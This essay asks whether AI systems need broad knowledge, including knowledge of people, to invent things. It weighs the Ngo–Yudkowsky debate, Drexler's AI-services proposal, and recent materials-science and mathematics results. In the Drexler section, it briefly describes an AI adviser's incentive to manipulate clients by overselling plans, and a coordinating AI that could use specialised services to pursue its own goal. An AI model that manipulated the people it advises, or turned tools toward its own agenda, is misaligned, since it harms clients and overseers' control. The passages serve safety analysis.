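If a pair of journals would appear 100 times by chance, with a standard deviation of 10, but actually appears 60 times, its z-score is −4 and the pair is unusual. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of about 22 with *Experientia* but about −18 with *Life Sciences*.

For each paper, the researchers recorded whether its typical pair was more conventional than that of most papers, and whether its most unusual pairs scored below zero. They counted a paper as a hit if it was in the most-cited 5% after eight years.

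| | Some unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional overall | 9.11% were hits | 5.82% |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers were thus very conventional work with a few unusual additions. Papers by three or more authors included unusual pairs 49.7% of the time, compared with 36.1% for papers by single authors. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) repeated the analysis on a different database of almost 38 million papers and closely reproduced the link with citations.

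Novelty looks riskier by other measures. According to *International Research Collaboration* (2018), Stephan and colleagues found that more novel papers were more likely to be either a big hit or ignored. Ke and colleagues recount a similar result for patents, where new combinations received fewer citations on average but their citation counts varied more. Someone who needs a single decisive invention can accept many failures if tests are cheap enough to find the success among them.

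None of these studies shows that an inventor has to understand people. A chemist who cites a biology journal is still within natural science, so a model trained on all the natural sciences could make the same connection. But the result is evidence against training a model on only one branch of chemistry, because the unusual additions often come from outside the field.

### Whether one person has to make the connection

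The fact that an organisation had broad expertise does not show that any one person in it needed that breadth. BASF employed both chemists and metallurgists, and the chemists could have asked the metallurgists to find out why the tubes had burst. But somebody had to suspect that the steel was reacting with the hydrogen and was not merely too thin. Bosch's training in both chemistry and metallurgy probably helped him see this sooner.

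In *The renaissance of the "renaissance man"?* (2012), Melero and Palomeras used patents to follow inventors in the electrical and electronics industry. They found that teams with generalists, people who had worked on many kinds of technology, did better than teams of specialists who covered different subjects. In *The Renaissance Man is not dead!* (2015), they concluded that even when two teams have the same total variety of knowledge, having some of that variety in one person helps a team combine it. They expected the benefit to be greatest when a project is uncertain, and noted that a generalist brings less depth.

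This is evidence against a team made up only of narrow experts, but it doesn't show that the generalist has to be the best engineer on the team. A human could be the generalist while a restricted AI supplies the specialist knowledge. That would work as long as the human understands enough of the AI's output to notice when two parts belong together, but less well if the important connection was between two facts that only the AI knew.

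The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) describes research showing that the impact of scientists' work declines the further they move from their earlier subjects. The evaluator thought that the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the decline. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a similar penalty for changing fields among applicants for doctoral degrees, who have hardly any reputation to lose. A recommendation from somebody who had published in the new field appeared to remove about three quarters of that penalty. Part of the penalty may therefore reflect how other people judge newcomers, which would not limit an AI. But applicants who changed fields and were admitted were also less likely to graduate, which suggests that missing knowledge matters too.

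### Four successes are not a fair sample

All four projects are famous because they succeeded on a large scale, and anything made on a large scale needs managers, suppliers and many kinds of engineer. Choosing famous cases therefore makes broad expertise look necessary even if it isn't. If 80% of ambitious projects employed a broad range of experts, and broad and narrow projects succeeded equally often, four successes picked at random would all be broad 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

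A fairer test would include broad projects that failed. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. The project brought together reactor physicists, metallurgists, aircraft designers and radiation experts, but no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. A fairer test would also include discoveries by people working nearly alone. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays this way in 1895, and surgeons were using them within months.

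The studies of papers and patents avoid this problem because they include millions of unsuccessful works, but they measure success by citations, and very few of those works changed what anyone could do. They also can't separate the effect of breadth from the possibility that better scientists attract more varied colleagues. The four cases help show where in a project each kind of knowledge entered, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a narrower project would succeed.

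### Specialists with general minds

A more serious objection to comparing human specialists with a restricted AI is that human specialists can quickly learn what they don't know, understand a vague request and ask a colleague for help. Before the war, Randall had worked mainly on materials that glow, but he and Boot began looking for a powerful source of short radio waves in late 1939 and had one within months. Many of the physicists who then designed radar sets in America had been studying atomic nuclei.

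A domain-restricted AI might have none of these abilities. If it couldn't read a telephone engineer's complaint about aircraft, it could not have made Wilkins's suggestion. The success of a team of human specialists therefore shows that an invention can be divided among minds with different knowledge, but not among minds without general intelligence. Randall's change of subject is also slight evidence for Yudkowsky, because it shows how easily a capable mind applies itself to something new.

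Lockheed's program is a better comparison for a restricted AI, since it could do only one thing. It succeeded because Overholser had already turned a question about aircraft into one about flat panels. An AI system made of several specialised parts would need a person or another AI to reframe the problem for each part in the same way.

### Von Neumann's opinions

Yudkowsky gave the mathematician John von Neumann as an example in a discussion with Ngo on 8 September 2021. The topic was how much an AI slightly beyond human ability would share people's inconsistencies, which Yudkowsky thought already begin to fade in the most capable people. Von Neumann had helped to generalise utility functions (numerical scores that represent what someone wants). Yudkowsky said that von Neumann's achievements were not those of "some very specialized hypernerd" who thought only about mathematics, science and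 engineering and never formed opinions about politics.

Von Neumann's expertise was broad. He worked on quantum mechanics, helped to found game theory and was a consultant at Los Alamos. He also held strong views on strategy, reportedly favouring an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build up its forces. In 1955 he joined the commission that ran America's nuclear programme.

Von Neumann's breadth clearly helped him invent. In 1944 he happened to meet Herman Goldstine, a mathematician working on an early electronic computer, at a railway station. Von Neumann needed faster calculations for his work at Los Alamos and understood the logic well enough to improve on the machine. The following year he wrote an influential description of how to build a computer that stores its own program. This required him to connect mathematics, physics and engineering, but his opinions about the Soviet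 Union contributed nothing to the design.

One man is also a poor basis for a general rule, especially a man remembered partly for his range. Paul Dirac, whose equation led to the prediction of antimatter, was known for saying very little and caring about few subjects besides physics. He shows that brilliant work in one science doesn't require an interest in power. He isn't an example of a mind unable to learn about politics, though, since he presumably could have done so if he had wanted to.

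Ngo's account of evolution also predicts that gifted people will think about politics, since he believed that competition for status had shaped every human brain, including von Neumann's. Von Neumann had also lived among people and read a great deal of history. The example is therefore a fair warning about a general language model, which is trained on the same history, but it is much weaker evidence about a system trained only on crystal structures and reaction energies.

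## Specialised models, combinations of them, and general agents

Von Neumann knew many subjects, but most organisations get breadth by employing people who each know one. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) suggested that advanced AI could work the same way, as a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded task with bounded time and resources. Together, the services could do things that none of them could do alone, including engineering design and scientific research.

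### AI services

Drexler argued against the assumption that very capable AI would be a single agent with its own goals. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" takes the place of "general" in AGI. The collection of services can keep growing because one of them develops new ones. If engineers need to predict how a glue ages and no service can do it, a development service trains one that can.

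He expected specialisation because many bodies of knowledge hardly depend on each other. One person can learn organic chemistry while another learns financial management, and merging the two jobs would gain little. Even within engineering, the methods for designing computer chips differ from those for aircraft structures. Some AI systems also divide work among their parts in ways nobody specified. In a translation system from 2017, a managing component sent each piece of a sentence to a few of the system's thousands of small networks. The networks all had the same design, but each came to specialise in particular features of language during training.

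A collection of services needs a way to find the right one for each task. Drexler suggested describing tasks and services as vectors, or lists of numbers, and choosing the service whose vector points in the most similar direction. The usual measure is

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Suppose the first number in each vector stands for molecules and the second for heat. A task about heat flowing through a plastic might have the vector (0.6, 0.8). A service that models plastics, at (0.8, 0.6), has a similarity of 0.96 to the task, while one that only predicts molecular shapes, at (1, 0), has a similarity of 0.6. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers. If no service is close to a task, the collection has to develop one.

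Drexler thought such a collection would be safer than a single agent because developers would select each service for doing its own task efficiently, and anything else it did would waste computing. Although each service's task is narrow, its knowledge need not be restricted to one domain. His example was a translation system that knows history, chemistry and human motives but only translates text. Someone could add a domain restriction by building the collection only from services that know nothing about people.

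### What a coordinator has to know

Something still has to divide an invention into tasks and combine the results. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo argued that this coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world, great skill at planning, and the ability to follow projects for a long time. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the services to pursue that goal. Ngo saw a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

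Ngo also doubted that many tasks divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. Developers could let training find the divisions, but then nobody might understand what each part does. Ngo pointed out that if such parts counted as services, so would each lobe of the human brain.

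Drexler argues in his report that a manager of specialists needs only a limited part of their knowledge. This is true of depth, since somebody can run a chemical plant without being able to work out a reaction mechanism. But Ngo's objection was about breadth, and a plant manager does need to know what customers want and whether a supplier is telling the truth. The coordinator is therefore the part most likely to need knowledge about people, even in a collection of services that are meant to have none.

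Drexler proposed a way to give an AI adviser less reason to manipulate the people it advises. An adviser scored on actual results maximises a plan's value if carried out, multiplied by the chance that the client accepts it. It would prefer an oversold plan worth 8 with a 90% chance of acceptance (7.2) to an honest one worth 10 with a 50% chance (5). If developers instead score the adviser on what would happen given that the client accepts, it would prefer the honest plan. This removes the reward for persuasion but doesn't make the plan safe. Drexler also conceded that competition between companies would often favour advice that appeals to clients over advice that helps them.

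Four years later, in a review of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, one general technology, the language model, was translating, writing code and answering medical questions. He thought this significantly but not decisively weakened his argument that a unified system would be more complicated than a collection of systems. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents are more valuable or safer. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that people can direct very strong AI through structured workflows, without agents that pursue their own agendas.

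### A general agent with specialised tools

In November 2026 a materials science group tested an arrangement much like the one Ngo had described, with a general agent coordinating specialised models. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, connected ten years of their group's work to Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, running the general language model Claude Opus 5.5. They did not retrain the model or write a new agent. They gave it six kinds of resource:

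- Alexandria, a database of about 15 million quantum calculations on crystals;
- a generative model that proposes new crystal structures;
- a model that calculates the forces between atoms, so that a proposed structure can settle into its stable shape;
- models that predict properties such as hardness or the absorption of light;
- a "reaction graph", which lists what happens when two compounds meet;
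- scientific papers, together with the group's own procedures, rules of thumb and facts about compounds.

To make the reaction graph, the researchers calculated the lowest-energy products for every possible pair of 193,416 stable compounds. About 17.4 billion pairs react, and 1.3 billion can stay in contact unchanged. Chemists need to know both, because the ingredients have to react with each other but the product must not react with its container.

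Barium titanate, a ceramic used in electronics, shows how far the graph can narrow a search. The graph contains 23.4 million pairs of compounds with the necessary elements. In 688,006 of them, all the barium and titanium ends up in the product. Only 284 of those leave a by-product that a laboratory can easily remove, and six leave no by-product. Chemists already knew four of the six. The agent found that one of the other two came from an error in the database.

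### A material for solar cells

The researchers asked the agent to find a cheap, non-toxic material that someone could make into a solar cell but nobody had yet tried in one. The agent then worked alone, making 45 tool calls in 4 minutes and 20 seconds.

The agent began by searching for stable compounds with a band gap between 1 and 2 electronvolts. The band gap is the energy that light must supply to free an electron, and the ideal for a simple solar cell is about 1.34 electronvolts. Its first choice was a sulfide of strontium and tin, SrSnS₂. According to the reaction graph, making this compound from two simpler sulfides would release only 0.006 electronvolts (6 meV) per atom.

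That is too little to keep the atoms in order. If strontium and tin atoms can swap places freely, disorder lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 for each of them. At 1,000 K this is about 60 meV, or 30 meV averaged over all the atoms in the compound, since half are sulfur. The furnace would probably produce a random mixture, so the agent dropped the idea.

The agent settled on Sr₂ZnP₂, a compound of strontium, zinc and phosphorus that chemists had made once, in 2011. It found no measurement of the compound's band gap and no suitable calculation in the database, so it ran a property model, which predicted 1.63 electronvolts. The researchers later did the full calculation and got 1.64 for a direct transition, the kind that absorbs light most strongly, and 1.50 for the smallest gap.

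The agent also wrote instructions for making the compound. It recommended a crucible of boron nitride, graphite or magnesium oxide, because the product would attack bare silica or alumina. The instructions were to hold the mixture near 400 degrees Celsius while the phosphorus reacts, then heat it to between 900 and 1,000. The agent warned that the product gives off phosphine, a poisonous gas, when it touches water. It also listed the impurities an X-ray test might show and the cause of each. Sr₃P₂, for example, would mean some of the zinc had boiled away.

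The researchers then put the same question to the same agent with fewer tools.

| | All tools | No reaction graph | Web search only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 45 | 20 | 5 |
| Time | 4 min 20 s | 2 min 41 s | 1 min 1 s |
| Proposal | Sr₂ZnP₂ | KCuZrS₃ | Ba₃Zr₂S₇ |
| Band gap (electronvolts) | 1.63, from a property model | 0.90 in the database; the agent argued for 1.3 to 1.9 | About 1.3 or 2.0, in conflicting papers |
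| Instructions | Ingredients, container and temperatures, checked against reaction energies | A method from a 1992 paper that the agent could not open | A recipe adapted from a related compound |

With only web search, the agent chose a compound that materials scientists were already discussing, and it could not check whether the compound was stable. With the database but not the reaction graph, it could find a less familiar candidate but could not check the recipe. It still rejected SrSnS₂, this time because several arrangements of the strontium and tin atoms had almost the same energy. The general model could therefore partly make up for a missing tool.

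Each answer comes from a single run, and another run with the same tools might have produced a different compound. Pires and colleagues call the runs examples, not statistics. Removing the reaction graph also removed the group's written procedures, rules of thumb and table of facts about compounds, because they were all on the same server, so the comparison can't show how much the graph itself contributed. The researchers checked the proposals with further calculations but did not make the compounds.

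In a longer conversation, the agent made a mistake but also recommended the calculation that revealed it. The researchers asked for a material that would survive air and moisture, and the agent designed Sr₂ZrCu₂S₅ by replacing two elements in a known sulfide. When they asked for new structures, it used the generative model to find a new form of a related compound, SrZrCu₂S₄. It kept the first material as its main choice and the second as a backup, but recommended calculating the first one's band gap more accurately before any experiment. The researchers calculated both band gaps and found that the first material's was 0.98 eV, too small for a good solar cell, while the backup's was 1.63 eV.

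In another test, the agent found a barium zirconium sulfide in the database that nobody seemed to have reported. If the calculations were right, a known sulfide should be slightly unstable. The two possibilities differed by 18 meV per atom, but calculated energies for sulfides are typically off by 83 meV per atom. The agent therefore suggested heating the known compound with barium sulfide to see which one formed. It could account for the error because the researchers had built the size of the error into its tools.

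These runs are good evidence that specialised data and models make a general agent better at chemistry. They can't show that the tools need a general agent, because Claude Opus 5.5 directed every one.

### Why chemists avoid the strongest reactions

Pires and colleagues also tested how well the reaction graph predicts what chemists do by comparing its suggestions with recipes that other researchers had extracted from published papers. Choosing the reaction that releases the most energy, and so has the strongest tendency to happen, picked out the chemists' ingredients less often than chance. Such reactions tend to use reactive metals, carbides or peroxides, which chemists do not handle in air.

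The graph also leaves out some chemistry. Its energies are for absolute zero, so they ignore the extra disorder when a gas escapes, which drives many reactions in a furnace. In the graph, 95% of published recipes that give off a gas appear to absorb energy. The graph also wrongly predicts that strontium sulfide won't react with water. The agent did not rely on that prediction, so it treated its own compound's resistance to moisture as unknown and suggested soaking a sample to test it.

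The researchers concluded that knowledge of handling, availability, hazards and earlier practice has to come from outside the graph, and that a language model with access to papers can supply it. Little of this knowledge would help anyone manipulate people. Some of it is chemistry, such as whether a powder catches fire. The powder's availability and price are facts about the economy, but a restricted AI could get such facts from a table, and the group had already put some of them in one.

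A simple rule that needs no language model also did surprisingly well. Pires and colleagues ranked routes by how few ingredients they used, and broke ties by how little energy they released. The chemists' choice came first in 44% of 1,510 recipes and was among the top ten in 92.5%. The median number of candidates was 42, so a random order would put the chemists' choice first about 2% of the time and in the top ten about 24% of the time. The chemists' choice isn't necessarily the best route, however, because it also depends on habit and on which ingredients were available.

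Pires and colleagues cite another comparison, by Staley and colleagues, on compounds of niobium and oxygen. Combining a language model's prior knowledge with a simulation of the chemistry produced more workable routes than a conventional search alone. The model's general knowledge helped, but a search program with a good table of practical facts might have gained some of the same advantage.

### Four new superconductors

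*Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ElementsClaw, a system that uses language models to direct specialised ones in the search for superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. The researchers got as far as making new materials. They argue that existing models can propose millions of materials and that the difficult part is deciding which ones to make.

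The specialised models are versions of Elements, which has a billion parameters and was trained on 125 million arrangements of atoms. One version predicts critical temperatures, another predicts stability and a third proposes structures. The temperature model first screened 72,000 materials, while GPT-5 searched the literature for experimental results. This produced a list of 158 known superconductors, 385 materials known not to be superconductors and 981 that nobody seemed to have tested. A standard database was missing 66 of the known superconductors.

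ElementsClaw then used the tested materials to train a new version of Elements that separates superconductors from other materials. It applied this classifier to the untested materials and picked out promising combinations of elements. A screen of 2.4 million crystals took 28 hours of GPU time and produced 68,000 candidates. The researchers used the system's suggestions to make four new superconductors, with critical temperatures between 2.5 and 6.5 degrees above absolute zero.

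The four discoveries are real but not useful yet, because the niobium-titanium wire in hospital scanners already superconducts at about 9 kelvin. All four contain rhenium, so they are a poor guide to how many of the 68,000 materials would superconduct. People guided the system throughout, over many rounds of conversation.

GPT-5 contributed partly by turning scattered papers into examples that a specialised model could learn from. This requires reading human prose, which a domain-restricted AI might be unable to do. But a general model could prepare the examples once, and people could check them and give them to a restricted system. The restricted system would then do the inventing without ever seeing the papers.

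Li and colleagues also found that breadth helps within physical science. A model of the same size trained only on data for its final task did consistently worse than the one first trained on the 125 million structures. Those structures included molecules as well as crystals, and unstable arrangements as well as stable ones. None of them came from writing about people, so a domain-restricted AI could also be trained on them.

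### Where specialised models do better

In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) divides the AI that scientists use into specialised systems, assistants that respond to requests, agents that carry out longer tasks, and systems that also run physical experiments. Jedlička stresses that the categories overlap. ElementsClaw and the agent in Bochum are general agents that get many of their numbers from specialised systems.

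They do so because specialised models are better at that part of the work. Given a crystal's structure, the property model that Pires and colleagues used predicts the band gap with an average error of 0.17 electronvolts. When Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the gap of KCuZrS₃ from similar compounds it remembered, it could only narrow the value to a range 0.6 electronvolts wide. This is only one case, and chemists had not measured the real gap, but an agent with a good property model gains little by estimating properties from memory.

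Geometry provides a more direct comparison. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, combined a rule-based program with a language model that DeepMind trained from scratch on 100 million artificial theorems and proofs. The language model learned only geometry. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. GPT-4, the leading general model of the time, solved none of them.

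A domain-restricted AI beat GPT-4, a far larger general model, at geometry proofs. These take some ingenuity, since many require drawing a line or point that isn't in the question. The comparison is out of date because general models have improved enormously since GPT-4, but it shows that a model can learn this kind of step without learning anything about people.

### Mathematics as a test of the 2021 expectations

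On 4 October 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics seemed shallower than science. Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", though he expected it to need new methods fairly close to those that had worked for Go. Yudkowsky thought mathematics might not be as shallow as Go, and pointed out that "Go has fallen and Math has not". He said he would be about equally surprised to learn that advanced mathematics was harder than inventing nanotechnology or that nanotechnology could be built by thoughts too shallow to notice humans.

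AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, fits that description well. It is based on AlphaZero, a successor to DeepMind's Go program. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A neural network suggests the next step, a search explores where the suggestions lead, and each successful proof becomes training data. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's Olympiad, and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Their 28 points were one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days to find.

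Even AlphaProof was not fully domain-restricted. Its network first learned from computer code and mathematical text, and a version of Google's general model Gemini translated about a million problems into Lean for AlphaProof's training. But AlphaProof had far less general knowledge than a chatbot.

At the next year's Olympiad, general language models from OpenAI and DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. In mathematics, then, specialised systems led for a while before general ones overtook them.

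In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that had stood for 80 years, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The mathematician Paul Erdős had conjectured that, among n points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only very slightly faster than n. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which this number grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ), for some fixed δ greater than zero. OpenAI said that this was a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, tailored to search for proofs or aimed at this problem.

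In September 2026 OpenAI solved a much more famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by mathematicians, proved that the flow can develop a singularity in a finite time. A singularity is a point where the equations break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the agents used an unreleased model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" and that the work cost millions of dollars.

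*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own account, which gives the best indication of how general the system was. OpenAI set its model to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few other important ones. These problems come from very different parts of mathematics, so OpenAI had not built a specialist in fluids. The agents found the Navier–Stokes solution in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 to put the proof into Lean and check it. The account shows breadth across mathematics, but not how much of the model's training was mathematical.

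The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems before OpenAI's announcement. Willison recounts that they used Claude and Codex, both general commercial systems, extensively and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI's approach was similar to theirs. When Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had access to their work, the company replied that it did not look up user data. Whether the model had access matters here because a human idea about where to look could have saved the agents much of the hardest thinking.

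AI has solved great problems in mathematics before anyone has a nanosystem, which is the order Ngo and Yudkowsky expected. The phrase "like Go" suggested narrow systems, as a Go program can only play Go, but the models behind the unit-distance result and Buckmaster and Alpöge's work can also write essays and computer programs.

It is harder to say whether the thinking was shallow. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. That work could consist of an enormous number of ordinary steps, or it could include a few deep ideas among many failures. In 2021 Yudkowsky worried that people could buy more shallow thinking than ever before and might find surprising uses for it.

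Mathematics may also have come first because its answers are easier to check. Pires and colleagues note that a proof assistant or a referee can check each step of a proof, whereas confirming that a material is stable takes at least a quantum calculation. These calculations typically have errors as large as the margins that decide whether a compound is stable, and a laboratory test often takes weeks. If checking is holding materials science back, faster laboratories and better simulators would help AI catch up, but they would help much less if science needs a deeper kind of thought.

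### The easiest route or the only one

Results from 2025 and 2026 strongly suggest that a general system is now the easiest way to get new science out of AI, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI needs broad knowledge to produce new science.

General systems are an easier route to transformative technology partly because companies spend so much more on them. Suppose a chemistry-only model needed a tenth as much computing as a general one to reach the same skill in chemistry. If developers gave it only a hundredth as much, it would do no better than a general model trained on a tenth of the usual computing. The fully trained general model would be better at chemistry, even though the restricted one made more efficient use of its training.

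General systems also save people work. The agent in Bochum needed 45 tool calls to design a solar material. A chemist who spent ten minutes on each call could coordinate the same specialised tools in seven and a half hours. No person could direct 10,000 agents step by step for 88 hours. People can therefore replace a general coordinator in short projects, but this gets harder as projects grow.

The materials projects also did not test the step Yudkowsky considered hardest, discarding the question and inventing new concepts. The agent that designed Sr₂ZrCu₂S₅ swapped elements in a known compound, as chemists have done for more than a century. ElementsClaw looked for more superconductors in families of metals already known to include some. A restricted system might have done either job if people had given it the right data.

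### What a controlled test would vary

Pires and colleagues changed the language model's tools but not the model itself. To find out whether breadth is necessary, researchers would have to vary what the model had learned and keep the tools the same. They could train one model on general text, another on text from mathematics and the natural sciences, and a third only on measurements, structures, equations and simulations. The models should be the same size and use the same amount of computing. The questions should be in a formal language that all three have learned, so that the third doesn't fail just because it can't read English.

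Researchers would have to run the comparison in two ways, because there is far less scientific text than general text. Training every model on the same small amount of data would remove the general model's main practical advantage. If each model were instead trained on all the suitable data, any difference might come from the amount of data rather than its breadth.

They should also vary the coordinator. They could run the same specialised tools under a general model, a restricted one and a human chemist, and record how much time people spent. This would directly test Ngo's objection to AI services.

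The score should come from laboratory tests rather than expert ratings, since a general model might be better at writing proposals that experts like. Researchers could count how often a proposed compound forms and has the predicted property. They would need about 97 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 40% at the 5% significance level. At A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days, the 291 attempts needed for three models would take about three months.

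Some tasks should require only adjusting a recipe, others choosing a compound, and a few should look impossible until someone reframes the problem. Researchers could base the last kind on recent discoveries and remove all mention of those discoveries from the training data. If the restricted models kept up with general models on the first two kinds but failed on the last, that would support Yudkowsky's view of invention. If they kept up on all three, that would support Ngo's hope that narrow systems can go much further.
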